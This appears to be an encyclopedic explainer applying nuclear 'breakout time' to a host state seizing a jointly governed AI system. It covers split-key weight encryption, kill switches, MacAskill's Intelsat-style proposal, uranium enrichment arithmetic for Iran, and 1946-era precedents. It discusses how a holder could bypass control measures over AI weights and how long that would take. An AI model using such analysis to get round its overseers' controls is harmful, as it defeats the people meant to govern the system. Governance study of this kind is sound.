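# Breakout time as a measure of how long a holder needs to seize a shared AI system

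## What a shared AI system is and what it means to seize one

Breakout time is how long a party needs, after deciding to break an arrangement, to gain the capability the arrangement is meant to deny it. The term comes from nuclear arms control, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made it widely known. It can also apply to a powerful AI system that several states might one day govern together. The computers that run the system would still have to be located in some country, and that country's government could decide to keep the system for itself. Breakout time would then be how long the government needed to take control of it.

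A shared AI system is one whose use is governed jointly by several parties, usually states. The holder is the party that has the hardware on its territory or in its physical possession, and the partners are the other parties with a say over the system. As of December 2026, such systems exist mainly as proposals, some of them detailed enough to reason about.

### Weights and compute

A modern AI model consists of a long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run data through the model on a large group of specialised chips, measure the error in its output, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, usually for weeks or months. After training, the weights are saved as a file. Running the model, which is called inference, means loading that file into the memory of AI chips, which then compute an answer to each request. The chips and the electricity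 that powers them are together called compute.

The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while training takes one massive, concentrated outlay however many people will use the model, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Extrapolating from past growth, the paper estimates that the leading training run of 2028 will cost about $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips about $20.6 billion. A party that obtains the finished model file avoids the cost of training. In some cases, according to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), it could then use the full model for a tiny fraction of that cost.

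Controlling a model mainly requires its weights in readable form and enough chips to run them. Treaties, votes and contracts restrain a determined state only to the extent that they keep it from getting one of the two. The state would also need the software that runs the weights and staff who know how to use it, but a holder that already hosts the system would probably have both.

The number of chips a holder needs depends on what it wants to do with the seized system. A single copy of a model can run on a few chips, but thousands of copies working around the clock on a military or scientific problem need a large data centre. A holder that wants to take decisive action, meaning a use of the system that leaves the partners unable to reverse the outcome, is likely to need a data centre of that size. It may already have one because it hosts the project.

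### Split keys, quorums and kill switches

Encryption scrambles the weights with a secret key, so that a copy of the file is useless to anyone without the key. Secret sharing divides the key itself among several parties. In the method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key $s$ becomes the starting value of a curve. Suppose there are nine parties and any six of them should be able to unlock the weights. A dealer picks random numbers $a_1$ to $a_5$, forms

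$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5$$

and gives party 1 the value $f(1)$, party 2 the value $f(2)$, and so on. Six points determine a curve of this type completely, so six parties can compute $f(0)$, which is the key. Five points do not. If the arithmetic runs over a finite set of numbers, five parties who pool their shares learn nothing whatever about $s$.

The six in this example is the quorum, the number of parties who must approve before the system may do something. The group can still unlock the weights if three of the nine lose their shares or refuse to cooperate, but any four can block everyone by refusing. The scheme is also vulnerable at the start, since the dealer knows the whole key and the others have to trust that no copy survives.

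A larger gap is that a quorum protects the weights in storage but not in use. Chips cannot run a large model on encrypted weights at any practical speed, so the weights have to be readable inside the machine while the model runs, and something else has to protect them then. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts where progress on AI security mattered most. Hardware enclaves that shield weights at runtime came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth, and both were listed as things still to be built.

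A kill switch lets a party disable the hardware or the model, ideally from a distance. It might cut the power, wipe the keys in the chips or destroy the chips. It is weak against a holder because the holder's engineers and soldiers are next to the machine. It also has no effect on a copy of the weights that someone has already moved off site.

Both devices address an older question. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a research direction called "shareable execution control", in which one institute lets a second control part of its use of a technology in exchange for the same right over the second institute's use. The paper adds that parties who distrust purely cryptographic sharing may prefer to divide up the physical components. It also warns that if the parties shut down their pieces too often, nobody will find the system worth sharing, and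 this warning applies to every kill switch.

### A reference case: "Intelsat for AGI"

Most proposals for joint AI projects are vague about who could physically do what. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill published by the research organisation Forethought, is an exception. MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but it is still the most useful example because it gives numbers.

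The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would get 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies that buy in would get no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

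Half of the project's compute would be in the US and the other half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give a part to each founding member, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so the US would need five others.

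MacAskill says these two controls guard against defection by the US, for example if it "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI".

The voting rules would be little help against a US that had seized the system. Under the draft treaty in the appendix, enforcing the project's own agreements is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. Everyone except the US together holds at most 48 per cent, so the US could lawfully block a vote to act against it. That leaves only the kill switches and the split weights as safeguards, and the draft treaty mentions neither.

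In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, MacAskill writes of the kill switches that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." He offers a milder variant, in which each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time if it thinks the others are breaking the deal. The US, as the holder, would find this easier to accept because it is less constraining. It would still have its own working chips after its partners had destroyed all of theirs.

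As holder, the US would also have other chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that it has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute. Private companies own much of that, but a government with readable weights could lose every chip in the shared data centres and still look for others nearby. Split weights therefore matter more than a kill switch when the US is the holder. For a holder with few chips of its own, the kill switch would matter more, and a working one might be enough to stop the seizure.

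The plan is named after Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the US started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and needed some allied support for important decisions. In 1973 new agreements capped its share at 40 per cent and began moving management of the system away from the American company that had run it. The precedent gives some reason to hope that a dominant state will accept limits, but it is weaker evidence about seizure because, as the same study acknowledges, the stakes of AGI are higher and its military uses more important.

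### Where other proposals put the hardware

The problem of the holder also arises outside MacAskill's design, because training favours large concentrations of chips at particular sites. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle powers, without the US or China, that would have a few core facilities. There would be fewer facilities than member states, so only some members would host one. In their notes, they count compute in foreign hands as a vulnerability, partly because a provider could exploit its physical access to the machines.

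Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an arrangement that favours the holder much more. He sketches a project between the US, its allies and leading companies, with the clusters inside the United States and American security agencies guarding them. The US government would most likely make the decisions after consulting the others, and allies would have a voice and could leave. The holder never gives up control under those terms, so it has hardly anything to seize and would need almost no time to get past the partners' controls.

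Other schemes specify who would govern the system in more detail than who would guard it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* would leave ultimate control of a European-led laboratory with its member countries. All such schemes risk what *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as the worst case, in which central control makes it easier for an oppressive or illegitimate government to monopolise the technology. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, prefer to avoid a single project and would let dozens of companies reach the frontier under a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

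Governments have begun to pool AI research. On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced a joint European AI laboratory in *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Seven countries are taking part, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. A joint laboratory becomes a shared system only when it has a model worth withholding and its members have a rule about who may use it.

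### Seizure, theft and withdrawal

A holder seizes a shared AI system when it takes for itself a system it has agreed to share. The machines may stay where they are, but control over them changes, and the partners lose their say, their access or both. The holder could do this openly, by sending troops to the data centre and cutting the cables, or covertly, by copying the weights and running them elsewhere while the shared system carries on as normal. Arms controllers call the covert route "sneak-out".

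Theft by an outsider differs from seizure by the holder, although both give the taker readable weights. An outside thief has to break in from a distance and then find its own chips. After a theft, the project still has its system, and all its members are victims, including the holder. MacAskill therefore treats the two dangers separately. Strong information security is meant to stop non-member states from stealing the weights, while the kill switches and split encryption are meant to guard against the US.

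Protecting a shared system against outside theft can weaken protection against seizure by the holder. A data centre that keeps out foreign spies has guards, vetted staff and sealed rooms, and in Belfield's design the holder controls all of these. Stricter secrecy also means that the partners see less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights in a small number of places, under security that another party can verify, so that it also protects against insiders. According to the same paper, security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build, and that estimate does not include making the security verifiable by the partners.

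Another case is a fight inside the holder's own government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project directly controlled by the US government alone and lists "internal power grabs" among the crises the project should prepare for. Such a project has no partners, so it cannot be seized in the sense used here. In a shared project, the partners would see a faction that took over the holder's state as simply another holder.

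Unlike seizure, lawful withdrawal follows the rules. In Belfield's design it is mainly a remedy for the allies, whose threat to leave gives them influence. It is a poor remedy against a holder, because departing partners take their money and staff but leave the data centre behind. If the holder itself withdraws, the outcome depends on the agreement. A good clause would set a notice period and settle what happens to the weights and chips before the holder can leave. MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Its text calls for an interim arrangement, with definitive terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the US announced its departure and kept the machines running, it could claim to be withdrawing, but the other eight founders would call it seizure.

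For the partners, how long a seizure takes would matter more than what it is called. If the holder needs a year to make its seizure last, the partners have time to protest, impose sanctions, cut chip supplies or use the kill switch, but if it needs only a weekend, they have almost none. After a point of no return, the partners' planned response no longer works. Before they agree to put the machines in any country, they need to estimate how many days the holder would take to get from its decision to that point.

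## How breakout time is calculated for uranium

Arms controllers have estimated breakout time for uranium for years, and anyone can repeat the calculation for Iran with published figures and a page of arithmetic. For Iran, breakout time is how long the country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb.

### One bomb's worth

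The breakout calculation ends when a state has one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, an amount set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. This is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains the explosion. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that a design with more high explosive could use somewhat less. Everyone still uses 25 kilograms, so the estimates are comparable, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI.

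Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Weapons designers want about 90 per cent uranium-235. At that purity, 27.8 kilograms of uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

### Separative work

A plant raises the share of uranium-235 by turning uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning it in centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas near the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants connect many into cascades in which each stage feeds the next. A small stream of enriched product comes out at one end and a large stream of waste, called tails, at the other.

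Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of tails, and that the fractions of uranium-235 in the three are $x_f$, $x_p$ and $x_w$. Since no uranium disappears,

$$F = P\,\frac{x_p - x_w}{x_f - x_w}, \qquad W = F - P$$

and the separative work is

$$S = P\,V(x_p) + W\,V(x_w) - F\,V(x_f), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

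The value function $V$ is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. $S$ therefore measures how much better sorted the uranium is at the end than at the start.

For one significant quantity from natural uranium, take $x_f = 0.00711$, $x_p = 0.9$ and tails of 0.3 per cent, so $x_w = 0.003$. The plant needs 6,063 kilograms of feed and leaves 6,035 kilograms of tails. The three values of $V$ are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, which gives

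$$S = 27.8 \times 1.758 + 6{,}035 \times 5.771 - 6{,}063 \times 4.869 \approx 5{,}360 \text{ SWU}$$

or 193 SWU per kilogram of product. The choice of tails matters. Henderson gives figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, who worked with tails of 0.4 per cent and got 170.42 SWU per kilogram. The formula above gives the same number. At that setting a bomb's worth costs about 4,730 SWU but uses up eight tonnes of natural uranium instead of six, so a state in a hurry can waste uranium to save time.

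Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, those seven are mixed with about 184 other atoms. At 60 per cent about five others remain, and at 90 per cent fewer than one. The table shows how this affects breakout time, assuming tails of 0.3 per cent and 5,060 centrifuges that each deliver one SWU a year without breaking down.

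| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 12.7 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 4.5 months |
| Enriched to 19.75% | 128 kg | 520 SWU | 5 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 9 days |

Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser of Princeton call a stock of low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". Breakout time depends on that stock at least as much as on the number of centrifuges.

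### The 2015 deal's numbers

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal Iran reached in 2015 with six countries and the European Union, limited both Iran's centrifuges and its uranium stockpile. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with 5,060 of its oldest model of centrifuge, the IR-1. For fifteen years, it could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

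The output of an IR-1 is the least certain input to the calculation. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, put it at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a fact sheet from the months before the deal. Richard Nephew, who had worked on the American side of the talks, defended one SWU a year in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, because it fitted Iran's eight years of running the machines and he doubted that Iran had been hiding their true performance.

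At one SWU a year each, the permitted machines would take 12.7 months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. Using the permitted stock as well cuts the time to 10.5 months. The stock is 300 kilograms of gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, since uranium makes up only about 68 per cent of the gas's weight. Enriching all of that uranium to 90 per cent yields 7.6 kilograms and takes about 530 SWU. Making the other 20.2 kilograms from natural uranium takes about 3,890 SWU, for a total of about 4,420 SWU.

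That is slightly less than the promised year. If each machine delivers only 0.75 SWU, breakout takes 14 months, and at 0.87 SWU it takes 12. The official figure therefore requires only the modest assumption that the machines run somewhat below their best.

The calculation also gives a figure close to the "about two months" that Secretary of State John Kerry described as the starting point. Iran was operating around 10,180 IR-1s in late 2014, according to an essay that the Foreign Policy Research Institute published during the talks. It also had tonnes of low-enriched gas, of which about 1,100 kilograms is enough for one bomb. Starting from that stock, Iran needed 1,920 SWU, which its running machines could deliver in 2.3 months at one SWU each a year, or three months at 0.75. Neither limit would have achieved much alone. Breakout would have taken 4.5 months if Iran had cut its machines to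 5,060 but kept its stock, and about five months if it had cut its stock to 300 kilograms but kept its machines.

Critics disputed the inputs. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" that Iran would break out with only the 5,060 permitted machines when it could keep roughly 14,000 more in storage as spares. Nephew agreed that Iran would use the spares but pointed out that installing, balancing and spinning up centrifuges is slow. Iran had added slightly more than 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the year after. If it had matched its best year's pace from the first day of a breakout, the 10.5-month estimate would have fallen to between seven and eight months. But inspectors could hardly have missed the installation, so they would have had early warning of the breakout.

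### Where the year came from

Diplomats wanted enough time to detect a violation and respond to it. The idea is older than the Iran talks, since the American Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 already relied on a warning period after a country seized nuclear plants. Heinonen defined the time needed as detection time plus action time. If Iran did not hide its work, he expected the IAEA to notice within two weeks at worst, and its board to take another week or two over a formal step. Concealment would lengthen detection, since laboratory results from swabs and dust samples would take at least two months and a second round would add another month. He estimated that this would leave other governments three or four months to act, which he considered extremely short.

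None of this explains why the target was twelve months. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay quotes Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in the Obama White House, as saying that a one-year breakout time was what the administration needed "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that a State Department official later described breakout to its researchers as "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the talks. The two accounts are compatible, because negotiators needed one number to combine a dozen technical limits into something they could bargain over and defend, and a year was long enough for diplomacy and easy to explain.

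The IAEA sets its inspection deadlines more systematically, starting from "conversion time", its estimate of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. Conversion time is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of them, one to three months for the same materials inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched or natural uranium. The agency plans its inspections to detect a diversion in about the same time. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary lists the resulting goals as one month for material a state could use in a bomb directly, three months if that material is still in spent fuel, and one year for material that first needs further enrichment or a reactor.

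The month between inspections is longer than the one to three weeks needed to turn highly enriched uranium into metal parts, so a state that diverted the uranium the day after an inspection could have the parts before the next one. The IAEA partly makes up for this by assuming the worst about everything else: that the state already has the workshops, has practised with substitute metal, and has built and tested the rest of the device.

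### What the figure leaves out

That last assumption draws the most common complaint about breakout time, that it leaves out the time needed to build the weapon. After enrichment, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, machine a core, assemble it with explosives and detonators and, for a usable weapon, fit it to a missile. When the deal was concluded, American intelligence estimated that this work would take about a year. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in 2023 that it would take "several months". An assessment for Israel's defence minister in 2020 implied that a bomb would take about two years.

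The omission can be dangerous. The Arms Control Association warns that people who mistake breakout time for the time needed to build a bomb may conclude that a state must be stopped before it has the uranium, and use this to justify a military strike. The measure can be defended because enrichment is the hardest part of building a bomb and the easiest to watch. Work on the core and the explosives needs little space and leaves few traces, and a state can do it before or during enrichment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the intelligence estimate for the deal assumed Iran would do this work in parallel with enrichment. On that assumption, the two one-year estimates overlap, so a weapon would take about a year in total.

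The calculation also assumes that every centrifuge runs perfectly, which Henderson calls unlikely even without the sabotage that had plagued Iran's programme. Real operators have to rearrange cascades, and they lose machines and waste material. Ignoring these problems is on the safe side for a government planning its response, since Iran would probably take longer than calculated. But the estimate can also be too long. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay points out that North Korea had taken less time than expected to reverse similar steps that disabled its equipment, and that nobody had a full count of Iran's centrifuges. A breakout estimate is therefore not a guaranteed minimum, although people often use it as one.

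The most serious gap in the calculation is that it leaves out sneak-out, which for uranium means enriching at secret sites. The one-year breakout time applied only to declared plants, but American intelligence had judged that Iran would more likely use undeclared ones if it decided to build a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Heinonen listed programmes that had surprised the outside world, including Soviet centrifuges, which went undetected for years, and a Syrian reactor. He also described a hybrid, in which Iran would produce low-enriched gas openly and move it to a small hidden hall for the last steps.

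The limits on declared plants did make sneak-out harder, even though the headline figure did not measure it. A secret hall with 300 of Iran's more advanced IR-2m machines, at Heinonen's estimate of five SWU a year each, would need more than three and a half years and six tonnes of feed if it started from natural uranium. It would also have to stay hidden throughout. Such a hall would be quick only if it started with a large stock of enriched uranium. Nephew also argued against Kuperman's proposal to destroy Iran's spare centrifuges, because Iran would then have demanded a factory to replace broken ones, and the factory's legitimate purchases would have masked illicit ones.

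A slower variant is creep-out, where a state edges past the limits without a clear breach. Heinonen thought Iran had already done this. Under an interim agreement of 2013, Iran was to keep its low-enriched gas at or below about 7.5 tonnes, and he found no IAEA report that showed it below that limit. Nephew answered that Iran had repeatedly gone over the limit but had come back under it by each deadline. Both accounts can be true, which makes creep-out hard to respond to, because nobody was going to start a crisis over a few hundred kilograms that would probably be gone by the next deadline.

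Breakout estimates also assume that Iran would risk an attack for one bomb. The Arms Control Association considers this highly improbable, because Iran would have to rely on an untested device or use up its only one in a test. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay argues that even enough uranium for two bombs would provide a modest deterrent only if the first test succeeded. Enough uranium for three bombs would have taken Iran about three years to produce with the machines and stock that the deal allowed. On this view, the real breakout time was much longer than a year, and Kerry's two-month figure was needlessly alarming.

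The same essay raises a more basic doubt about whether the extra time would be useful. A few weeks are enough to bomb an enrichment plant, so additional months help only if a government already racing to build a bomb can be talked out of it. In the essay's view, Iran's could not, and it suggests that the certainty of a prompt attack might deter Iran better than a long period of deliberation. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, disagreed, arguing that a short breakout time would leave force as the only response.

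### How the year ran out

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. From July 2019 the IAEA recorded Iran exceeding one limit after another. In mid-2020 the Arms Control Association put breakout time at three to six months and noted that Iran was announcing its breaches in advance, apparently to win relief from sanctions. In February 2021 Iran ended the additional monitoring the deal required. By March 2022 a State Department official estimated breakout time at as little as a week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week".

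The reason was uranium enriched to 60 per cent. As the table shows, turning it into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb takes only about 126 SWU. Even the 5,060 old machines allowed by the deal would have needed only nine days, and Iran had many more, some of them several times as productive. The objection about a single bomb no longer held either. By the IAEA's figures, Iran had 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs, and the deal's machines could have enriched all of it to weapons grade in about three months. Inspectors were supposed to check such material monthly, so Iran could in principle have completed a breakout between two visits.

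An agreement can remove machines and uranium, but not engineers' experience. Returning to the deal would no longer have restored the one-year breakout time because Iran had learned too much from running better centrifuges, State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service.

As Iran's breakout time fell, the governments that were supposed to respond disagreed about what to do, and for a while the short breakout time protected Iran from the response it was meant to trigger. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, the United States worried in late 2023 and early 2024 that more pressure would push Iran to expand its programme. It persuaded Britain, France and Germany to hold back a censure at the IAEA in November 2023 and again in March 2024.

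The protection did not last. Iran's allies in the region took heavy losses, its missiles proved less effective than it had hoped, and Israeli strikes in 2024 damaged its air defences. Iran enriched more uranium without rushing to build a bomb. According to the same article, it also quietly stepped up research relevant to a weapon, which became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025. The United States joined the attack and bombed the underground enrichment plants. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later said the agency had no information at the time of a structured programme to build a weapon.

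The deal assumed that if a state broke out, others would notice and use the remaining months to stop it. Instead, Israel and the United States attacked Iran when its breakout time was less than a week, though no one has shown that it had decided to break out. The episode lends some support to Albright's point that a short breakout time leaves force as the only response. It also partly supports his critic, since fear of attack may have helped keep Iran from breaking out, though it did not stop Iran from shortening its breakout time.

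### What inspectors can see in December 2026

The strikes destroyed centrifuges more reliably than uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Much or all of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. A second American and Israeli campaign ran from 28 February 2026 into April. In May, American intelligence still estimated that Iran was nine to twelve months from a weapon, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon*.

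Nobody outside Iran can now check the inputs to the calculation. Before the strikes, the IAEA spent more than 1,000 person-days a year on inspections there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Since then it has inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, most recently in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). The agency can no longer report how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or what state the centrifuges are in, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). It has had to rely on commercial satellite pictures of the bombed sites. In February these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran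 had stored enriched material.

Iran also declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but inspectors have never seen it. The IAEA had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the site was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

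This would make sneak-out much faster. The hidden hall of 300 IR-2m machines would need more than three and a half years starting from natural uranium, but about a month starting from 42 kilograms at 60 per cent. American and Iranian officials have said that Iran has not resumed enrichment, and Iran's foreign minister says that the material lies under rubble and that there is no plan to recover it. A memorandum between the two countries in June 2026 repeats Iran's promise not to develop nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot confirm any of this. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained at the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November that the agency had lost track of the stock for a year and a half.

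Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. The attack, which took the place of a response to breakout, thus also ended the inspections that any later warning would depend on.

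## Earlier cases of a host that might seize shared or locked nuclear assets

Iran's breakout time measured how long it would take to produce a bomb's worth of uranium. A shared AI system would already exist, and its holder would lack only control over it. A few nuclear cases are closer to that situation, with plants or finished warheads on one state's territory while others owned them or held the codes. In such cases, nearly all of the breakout time is bypass time, the time the host needs to get past the controls. Officials and experts have estimated it several times, but no host ever completed a seizure, so nobody knows which estimates were right.

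### The international plants of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the chairman, David Lilienthal, who headed a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Governments and companies could do only the work the consultants considered safe, such as medical research.

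International ownership was meant to make cheating obvious. If only the Authority may run plutonium reactors, any other such reactor is a breach, and inspectors don't have to work out what its operator intends, as they would if states could run their own for peaceful purposes. The consultants thought a state interfering with one of the Authority's plants would be as clear a sign of danger as there could be.

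Those plants would still have to stand on some state's territory, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not expect the Authority to defend them. A United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". Instead, the Authority's charter would spread plants and stockpiles among states, so that a state seizing those on its own soil would face others with similar plants on theirs. Stockpiles would be small and the plants hard to convert to weapons work. The report estimated that a state would then need "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war, which would give the others time to prepare.

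This arrangement protects only countries that have plants. A small state without one would have to rely on a larger neighbour, as would partners without AI sites if the sites were divided between a few countries. There would also be no balance at the beginning, when all the big plants were American. The consultants told their government that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Other governments would therefore face several years with a single dominant holder that would lose little by leaving.

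The plan also relied on a physical lock called denaturing, mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. The mixture still works in a reactor but is unsuitable for bombs. Chemical methods cannot separate the two isotopes, so a state that seized the material would need an enrichment plant. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state diverting the material from one denatured power reactor might need "some two or three years" to make a small number of weapons.

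Newspaper readers had put too much faith in denaturing, so General Leslie Groves, head of the wartime bomb project, convened a group of its scientists. Their statement appeared on 9 April in a press release, the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Twelve scientists, including Oppenheimer, estimated that a state would probably need between one and three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, it would need only "some months". The scientists considered it unwise to count on even a year unless others had reasonable assurance that there were no such plants.

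The delay therefore depended mainly on what the host already owned, and centrifuges have since made it much shorter. Iran's 5,060 permitted centrifuges, for example, would need only about five weeks to produce enough material for one bomb from seized uranium diluted to just under 20 per cent. The consultants had expected separation plants to remain as huge as the wartime one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, but noted that this was "not a law of nature".

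Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it, and nobody built the Authority's plants. Events still tested one forecast by Acheson's committee, which had seriously doubted that any country other than Britain and Canada could develop atomic weapons within five years. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the forecast. Spies had given it much of the American design, but a host that has worked beside its partners for years would also start with a good deal of inside knowledge.

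### Jointly owned enrichment plants

Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom founded the enrichment company Urenco in 1971, which now operates plants in several countries. Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, describe its plant in the United States as a "black box", because Americans have no access to the technology inside. The arrangement has worked, but it is little evidence of whether a host would seize a plant, since the United States already has thousands of nuclear weapons and has no reason to seize one.

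Urenco's most damaging loss was the theft of its centrifuge designs by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who went on to lead Pakistan's bomb programme and later supplied the designs to Iran and Libya.

In 1974 Iran took over Sweden's 10 per cent share in Eurodif, a French-based enrichment consortium, and lent the company more than $1 billion in return for enriched uranium. Iran never received any, which its officials blame on American pressure on France. After long court battles France agreed to repay the money, but did not do so until 1991. As host, France already had the plant and could withhold deliveries without seizing anything. Iranian officials still give this as their reason for not relying on enrichment abroad, and most proposals for a consortium with Iran have faced the question of which country would host the plant.

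Thomson and Forden (2006), in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*, accepted that the plant would be in Iran. John Thomson was a retired British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden had worked for the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. Forden began in the summer of 2005 by looking for a design that Iran could not take over, according to The Tech (2008), the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

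*Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, published in The Forward, describes an enrichment plant that Iran, France, Germany and the United Kingdom would own together. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich anywhere else. Over seven years or more, the partnership would install about 50,000 Urenco centrifuges, whose sensitive parts only Urenco's nationals could handle. Foreigners would make up most of every shift. The centrifuges would contain self-destruct mechanisms in case Iran tried to keep them.

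The plant would have had a capacity of five million separative work units a year, according to Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*. It could have done enough enrichment for one bomb in less than ten hours, even starting from natural uranium. Converting the plant to make weapons-grade uranium would have taken longer, but production time alone would have given the partners almost no warning, so they would have had to rely on the time Iran needed to get the seized machines working.

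In a passage from *Jane's Intelligence Review* quoted by the arms control scholar Lewis, Forden and Thomson suggested a bearing that would fail if anyone stopped the rotor to convert the plant. They expected the part to be so difficult to make that Iran would need "a major development programme lasting many years" before it could use the machines. Lewis noticed that the most controversial part of the plan, supplying Iran with centrifuges 50 times as powerful as its own, also worked as a safeguard, because better machines would be harder for Iran to repair.

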